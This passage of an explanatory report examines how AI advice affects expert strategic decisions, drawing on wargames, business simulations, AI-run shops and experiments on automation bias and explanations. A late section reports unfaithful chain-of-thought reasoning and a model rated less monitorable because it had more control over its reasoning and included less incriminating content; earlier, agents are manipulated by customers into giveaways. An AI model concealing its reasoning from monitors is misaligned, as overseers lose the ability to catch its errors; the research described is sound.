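In a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute, an AI model behaved in almost the opposite way. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how an off-the-shelf model, which the report calls "ChatGPT 4.0", played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model pressured NATO with armed coastguard ships, export bans, staged media footage and dubious legal claims, but it never made a nuclear threat. Russia specialists thought it was more measured than the Kremlin.

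The institute's instructions penalised escalation because it risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, and Wolfe names this penalty as a likely cause of the model's caution. Comparing the two projects suggests that how much risk a model takes depends heavily on how people set up the task, but it can't prove that the scoring made the difference, because the projects also used different models, opponents and scenarios.

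The reviewers had another criticism that bears more directly on strategy. The model's moves were consistent from turn to turn, but it was often unclear what they were meant to achieve. It proposed a United Nations conference on the Arctic environment that served no apparent Russian goal. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland.

### Running a simulated battery company

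Business simulations are closer to the utility's situation. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years, setting prices, forecasting sales and dividing a small research budget between two technologies. The established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales fall around the fourth year. The new technology pays off only after several years of steady investment, so a player who waits for proof of demand will probably start too late. A player who spends too much on it too early uses up the profits that pay for the research.

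The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so the models couldn't recall published solutions. They scored each run by giving equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a fairly small model, did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the students' average. More advanced models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come first in the venture tournament. A model can therefore excel at predicting which projects will raise money and still do poorly at managing an investment over several years.

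The newer models tended to make good profits from the old battery and neglect its replacement. In one explanation, GPT-5 wrote "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times". QSC was the disguised name of the new technology. The simulation dismisses managers who miss their sales forecasts too badly or lose money for three years running, and some models scored lower because this ended their runs early. But the newer models also neglected the new technology in an easier version without dismissals.

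The result depends partly on the scoring. The standard instructions did not tell the models what to aim for, so maximising profit was a reasonable choice, but they scored badly because the researchers also valued growth. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to concentrate on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, which suggests that confusion about the goal was not the whole problem. With the same instruction, o3-mini did much worse because it spent so heavily on the new technology that it was dismissed early in the simulation.

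The comparison with students is also imperfect. They were taking a course on innovation that covered this dilemma, and they played at home without supervision. The simulation also rewards early investment in a new technology, so a cautious model might do better in a market where that technology fails.

General ability did not reliably predict performance in the simulation. Up to o4-mini, models with higher scores on a test of graduate-level science did better, but among the most advanced models, those with higher scores did worse. In the venture tournament, by contrast, models that did better on expert-level exam questions tended to predict better. Developers have released newer models since both studies, but the decline during 2025 is a reason not to assume that these would manage the battery company better.

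heise online's *AI as boss* reports a different weakness from an older experiment at the University of Cambridge, in which GPT-4o played a simulation of the American car industry against 344 students and bank managers. GPT-4o did better than the human players on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events. A company that judged it by its results in ordinary years would have missed this weakness.

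### Shops run by AI agents

A few trials have given AI agents real businesses to run instead of simulated ones. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, ran most of them. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company rented a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run the shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop. Luna hired two people but failed to schedule either for opening day, and one came in at the last minute.

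After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

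New shops often lose money at first, and four months' rent alone came to $30,000. The founders had not expected a profit, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. In addition, many of Luna's failures were in day-to-day management rather than strategy. But a strategy works only if someone sticks to it for years, and an agent that loses track of its own policies within months is poorly suited to doing so.

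Customers have also exploited agents' weaknesses, which nobody does in a forecasting contest. When an earlier agent ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices, employees talked it into steep discounts, Observer reports. Another AI-run machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal journalists manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot.

Andon Labs has had a more encouraging result in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona runs a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported favourably on its first two weeks, but customers' curiosity alone can fill a café for that long. In both cities, people at Andon Labs signed the lease, which was the hardest commitment to reverse, so neither trial tested whether an agent would have made that commitment wisely.

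## Whether experts notice when the system is wrong

Expert supervision depends on reviewers reliably catching mistakes like those in the battery simulation. Researchers have tested many times whether experts catch such mistakes. Experts often accepted wrong advice that they would probably have rejected on their own, but in some experiments they ignored advice that was better than their own judgement.

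### How automation bias arises

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied in the 1990s how pilots worked with cockpit computers that monitored the aircraft and suggested what to do. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the system didn't mention. The utility's financier would make an error of commission if she accepted an unrealistic battery lifetime. The reviewers made an error of omission when they didn't notice that the engine had dropped the factory scheme.

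In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually alerted them when a gauge needed a response. When the computer missed an event, these students responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges, unlike the computer, were always right. Airline pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator in 1998. All those who saw a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

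Part of the explanation is that people check less when checking rarely finds anything. If the utility's engine gets one recommendation in fifty wrong and a proper check takes a day, the engineer will need about ten weeks of checking to find each error. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes people becoming more overreliant as they repeatedly use systems that produce complete recommendations.

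Even a reviewer who pays attention tends to stay close to the first answer she sees, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers measure how far advice moves people by asking for an estimate before and after they see it. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final answer, the weight of the advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If a financier expects batteries to last 10 years, an AI system estimates 16, and she settles on 13, she has given the system's estimate a weight of 0.5. That is sensible if the system is about as accurate as she is and makes different errors. It becomes a problem if she gives bad advice nearly the same weight as good advice. If she sees the system's estimate before forming her own, she has no initial estimate to compare it with.

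Overruling a good system also carries a personal risk. Suppose the engine is right 95% of the time and the engineer 80% of the time on a choice between two options, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the engine will be right about 83% of the time. If she insists on her own view, she will usually be wrong, and her objection will be on record. If she always defers, she will look better most of the time but let through every error she noticed.

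While a system is new, experts may be blamed more for trusting it than for overruling it. But once planners have scheduled a project on the assumption that the board will accept the engine's recommendation, an expert who objects has more explaining to do than one who agrees. The experiments on attention and anchoring barely test this pressure, because participants seldom have a career at stake.

### Doctors who had learned about AI

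Doctors have taken part in many of these experiments. In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses alongside their usual references. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six diagnoses available to a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

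Doctors offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

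The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how far bad advice pulled doctors below their usual standard. Part of the gap between the groups may exist because good advice improved the other group's performance.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect more directly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

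| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but even they got more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how radiologists react to something they believe is AI. A real product might make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

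Clinicians make such mistakes with real patients too, though less often than these radiologists did. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment.

### Pathologists who changed their minds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again while seeing an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

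The AI system reduced the average error in the experts' estimates of tumour cell percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, for which the researchers used a threshold of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI system's side of this threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

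Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7% of all assisted assessments. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert had first been right and the AI system was wrong. But pathologists often disagree with their own earlier estimates, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may have been due to chance.

In their final estimates, experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier answer and 0.44 to the AI system's. They moved towards the system's estimates even when these were poor, though not as far. Under time pressure, the weight on the system's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts under time pressure did not switch to a wrong answer more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the system slightly less.

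### Teachers and a mark of five out of ten

The right answer was hard to find in these medical experiments, but Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made it easy to find in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers one pupil's exercise with five answers and told them which answers were right. The teachers also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI system. Some teachers saw a version with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw a version with one right answer, for which the fair mark was 2.

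When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark. Labelling the suggestion as coming from AI increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

The label therefore explains only a small part of the error. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's work also left much of the mistake uncorrected, although some may have disagreed with the researchers about what was fair. An organisation that replaces a human analyst with an AI system may find that its reviewers were never very good at catching the analyst's errors either.

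In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the result to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI system's ability below the colleague's whether the system was harsh or generous, and gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

A similar pattern appears in business advice, however. Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants Need Relationship Advice* reports that people are more likely to accept unwelcome advice, such as lowering the rent on a flat, from an AI system than from a human adviser. If this extends to strategy, the utility's board might scrutinize an engine's recommendation to build a plant more than a recommendation to cancel it.

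### Managers and the public

There is less evidence on managers, even though they make most strategic decisions. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, 2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than those who talked to their peers. But everyone forecast the same share, so the result depends on a single price movement, and an adviser that makes people too optimistic will seem accurate whenever the price happens to rise.

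Experiments with the public can use many more questions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested for cognitive surrender by giving 1,372 people a chatbot they could ignore and puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they had made a mistake. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback on each question reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

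These figures also support deferring. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, people with access to it do better overall when 25*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), which requires it to be right only about 38% of the time. Surrendering to a good system usually improves results, but a human check gives little protection when the system is wrong.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in people made no such difference among those who thought the guidance came from humans.

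In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Most board members probably belong to the group that knows a little, but the participants were ordinary citizens, not directors or officers.

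### Experts who ignore good advice

People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

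Experts can be especially reluctant to take advice from an algorithm. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, which leads people to count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a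 radiologist or the AI system, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

People can underuse an AI system's advice because they underrate the system or because they overrate themselves. In a fact-checking experiment described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people's overconfidence in their own information explained most of their mistakes in using the AI system. An organisation would not correct this overconfidence by publicising its AI system's accuracy.

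Doctors may also be less easily swayed by AI in ordinary practice than in a study with planted errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had worked with an AI system's assessment, and did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors didn't just copy the assessments, but the researchers looked for broad patterns and could have missed occasional cases where a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion.

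### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow advice when it confirms what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they report three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it.

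People did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three experiments. In the second, 904 citizens were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. This selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, even though the theory is about civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more careful.

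In strategic decisions, a director's favourite theory might bias her judgement of the system's advice, much as a stereotype can in other decisions. A utility engineer who has always distrusted batteries, for example, might examine a recommendation for battery storage line by line but approve one for gas after a quick look. Her overrides would then reflect her own preferences more than the system's errors.

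### What tips people one way or the other

The two groups of radiologists show that trust in an AI system depends on the situation. Many of those who read mammograms followed wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones in a row. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had information that the AI system lacked, and they trusted it too little. People tend to rely more on the system when it has recently been right and they have little other information to check it against, and less when they have seen it fail or feel sure of their own information.

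*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that clinicians also defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists are more likely to accept wrong advice. In the pathology study, time pressure had a similar effect on deference.

Based on these findings, the utility's reviewers would probably rely on the engine too much, because its forecasts are hard to verify, its failures are rarely visible, and the board wants an answer by a deadline. The engineer might still trust it too little on grid stability, where she has decades of experience. One public failure could also turn the whole organisation against the engine, even if it still had a better record than the staff.

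### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar measures, such as making people wait for the AI system's answer. These measures reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

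An organisation that adopts such a rule should therefore expect its staff to look for ways around it, such as typing a hasty guess. Even an honest initial judgement may not help if the engine has already chosen the options. The utility's reviewers would have to list their own options before opening the file, and somebody would have to compare their list with the engine's.

### Second opinions

Another person or AI system can give a second opinion. Smith School of Business describes an experiment in which people who always saw a second opinion relied less on wrong advice but also rejected more good advice. When they could choose whether to ask for one, overreliance appeared to fall without this side effect. But someone who has stopped thinking about a recommendation is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

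*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested an automatic version with 72 doctors who had received AI training. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the doctors diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT, this time version 5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and saw a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models from other families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

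This is one of the more encouraging results, but the doctors received the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The test may also have favoured the traffic light, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the other models were unlikely to repeat them. In a strategic decision, models trained on similar material could share a wrong assumption about future gas prices, and the light would be green despite the error.

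The utility's three human reviewers may provide little more than one opinion if they all read the same file in the same order. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems and follow wrong instructions. The Smith School of Business reports more favourable findings, including that groups are more confident when they overturn an AI system's wrong recommendation.

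### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested accountability in 2000. Students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. They also checked the gauges more often, so accountability addressed the lack of attention itself.

The same approach made no difference with the airline pilots in the 1998 study, who were told that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Professionals may be used to answering for their work, so an extra reminder may add little.

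Whether experts notice errors also depends on what they have to justify. If the utility's board asks the engineer to justify only her overrides, agreeing with the engine becomes the easy choice. The board could instead ask her to explain what she checked, whether or not she agreed. That would take more of her time, and she might still write a careful explanation for an answer she had simply accepted.

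### Training reviewers to expect errors

Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In the Greek study, teachers who felt confident with technology seemed more inclined than others to accept a harsh AI mark, though the differences between groups were uncertain. General familiarity with AI may therefore be a poor qualification for supervising it.

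Practice with actual failures looks more promising. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. Megalokonomou argues that trainers need to show people how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. She and her colleagues are still developing such a course for teachers, and its results are not yet known.

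In the crew experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A person can learn to question an instruction that looks odd, but when the system gives no warning, she has to keep looking for problems on her own.

### Changing what the system shows

An engine can either recommend an option or set out the evidence for each one and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared these two designs in an experiment with 20 cases. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations shifted how much evidence they required before making a particular decision. People who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but the amount of evidence they required shifted just as much. Such a shift changes which kind of mistake reviewers make, and a company that measures only accuracy would miss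 it.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how an AI system's design affects a strategic decision. The researchers taught 976 managers a method for basing decisions on explicit theories, then gave them a strategic problem. One group worked without AI, one used GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, and one used a system of three AI assistants designed around the method the managers had just learned.

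Highly educated managers became more overconfident and complacent, especially when they used the purpose-built system. More experienced managers kept their confidence in check and developed better theories with a higher chance of success. A system that reasons the way its user learned to may be easy to follow but also easy to agree with. The utility's engineers might therefore get more useful criticism from an engine that starts from different assumptions than theirs.

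The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the experienced managers would have caught a bad recommendation. No one carried out the strategies either. Still, the experiment suggests that experience making such decisions protects people better than formal education does.

### From repeated tasks to a single choice

Most of these experiments involve dozens of short tasks with known answers. The utility's reviewers have weeks to consider one decision that will affect their careers and customers, and they can call a battery supplier or commission another study. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who had real responsibilities and access to the underlying records, caught many of the tool's errors. Careful professionals may therefore accept obvious mistakes less often than the experiments suggest.

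Participants in experiments also see errors much more often than a board would. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the group given flawed recommendations saw errors in half of its cases, and 30% of the later mammograms contained errors. People have many chances to become suspicious of a system that is wrong this often, but hardly any with an engine that has been right for three years. The engine's reviewers might therefore be less alert than the doctors were.

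Reviewers also cannot rely on results to reveal the system's errors. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a medicine. Doctors treated the patients and saw that both groups recovered equally often, but still judged the medicine according to the classification. They made the same mistake when the medicine had no effect, and were no better at noticing the errors than lay people in an earlier study. The utility's staff will get much less feedback than these doctors did, and will probably interpret it in light of the engine's original forecast.

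Almost all these experiments also measure whether people accept a wrong answer they are shown. In strategy, the more serious mistake may be leaving out an option, such as the factory scheme, so that reviewers never see it. The early flight simulations are still among the few experiments that tested how often people notice what a system leaves out.

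## Whether explanations let an expert check a recommendation

Most reviewers in those experiments saw an answer with little sign of where it came from. A system that explains its recommendation gives the expert reasons to check as well as a conclusion, and a language model can now easily write a page of reasons for anything it recommends. But in many experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

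### Why a recommendation can be opaque

Suppose the utility's financier wants to know why the engine ranks storage above gas. Three obstacles could keep her from finding out, and each needs a different remedy.

A language model produces its answer from billions of numbers that its developer set through training, and even the developer can't tell from them why the model preferred storage. Researchers can trace parts of the computation, but only slowly and incompletely.

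The supplier may also withhold information. In the *Loomis* case, the company behind the risk score treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The engine's supplier might likewise refuse to disclose which weather records it used. The utility can solve this by negotiating a contract that guarantees access.

The argument may also be too long to check. An engine that compares forty combinations of technology, size and site could produce thousands of readable pages, more than three reviewers could get through in a month. More time and staff would help. A second AI system could summarise the file, but the reviewers would then have to trust the summary.

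### Plausible and faithful explanations

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against treating these steps as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer.

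Suppose an AI system recommends battery storage because the request mentioned that the chairman likes batteries, but its explanation cites falling prices. If prices are in fact falling, a financier checking the explanation could confirm every sentence and still not learn that the system would have recommended gas to a chairman with different preferences.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The reasoning fails the test if the model switches to that answer and never mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

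How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The utility therefore cannot use a single percentage to decide how far to trust its engine's reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and gave reasons each time. The utility could run a similar test by asking on separate occasions whether storage is better than gas and whether gas is better than storage. Contradictory answers would show that something is wrong, but the stated reasons might not be the real ones even if the answers were consistent.

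Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for this, along with a study in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that written steps influence the answer more when a problem takes more computation. The utility's engine probably needs its written steps to work out thirty years of costs, but it may not need them to form a general preference for storage, which could influence which costs it includes.

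*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between whether a model's explanation was unfaithful and whether its answer was correct. However, one of the paper's measures of unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, in every model and dataset tested. If that also holds for strategic advice, the stated reasons will be least reliable on the closest decisions, when a board most wants them.

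### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

More capable models won't necessarily give more faithful reasons. AI companies read their models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable if this works well. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

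OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A utility also has more reason to worry about mistakes than about sabotage. But the utility's reviewers would look for the engine's actual reasons in the same kind of text, and that text has become a less reliable guide in one leading model.

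Future models might not produce readable reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly and so can do more of the computation before producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no human could read a model's reasoning.

### Explanations that raise reliance

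Even a faithful explanation is useful to a reviewer only if it improves her decision. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the early studies that seemed to show such an improvement, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood its reasons.

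Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. With an added explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, their accuracy was 88%.

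Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Explanations written by a person instead of software did not significantly improve accuracy on either set of reviews. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result.

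In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations might increase reliance on bad advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing an AI recommendation. About half of them also saw how much each of the car's features had influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers altered some of the data fed to the AI so that its recommendations were wrong half the time.

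On average, participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation about once and corrected a mistake 0.6 times. People who saw explanations found the system more transparent. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to following wrong advice. A positive number in the table means that people who found the system more transparent followed more wrong advice.

| How perceived transparency was linked to following wrong advice | Estimate |
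|---|---|
| Directly | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the system more responsible for the result | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Understanding the system better was directly linked to following less bad advice, as designers hope. But it was also linked to more trust and a weaker sense of responsibility, which together more than cancelled out that benefit. The total link with following correct advice, 0.174, was almost the same as the one with following bad advice, so people who found the system transparent relied on it more whether its advice was right or wrong. The link through responsibility should worry the utility, because its engineer might check a recommendation less if she thinks of it as the engine's, even though an inquiry would treat it as hers.

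The study is weaker evidence that explanations do harm. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey afterwards, so the links among those three are correlations. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake.

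Explanations may also help less in harder cases. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 participants guessed people's professions from short biographies. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on the AI in easy cases. The benefit shrank as the cases became harder, and in the hardest ones the highlights tended to increase overreliance. Someone who can't tell whether a biography describes a professor or a physician learns little from seeing which words the AI used.

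### When checking is easier than solving

A difficult problem can still have an answer that is easy to check. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can check whether a marked path crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares such an explanation to a certificate in computer science, a solution that may take exponentially long to find but that a computer can check quickly.

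Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 tasks. The explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed a benefit from explanations. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks.

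In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people to test whether explanations make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions. The AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. Highlighting its path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because following them took too much effort. In a version where the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

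This result differs from Zhang's because a highlighted path is easy to check even in a large maze, while a highlighted word proves little about someone's profession. Explanations therefore helped with hard mazes but not with hard biographies. Because strategic decisions are hard, a good explanation could save experts a lot of work, but only on the parts they can check.

A perfect check would be very valuable. Suppose the engine is right with probability *a*, and the engineer is right with probability *h* when she works alone. If she can always tell whether the engine is right, and solves the problem herself when it isn't, their combined accuracy is

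*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

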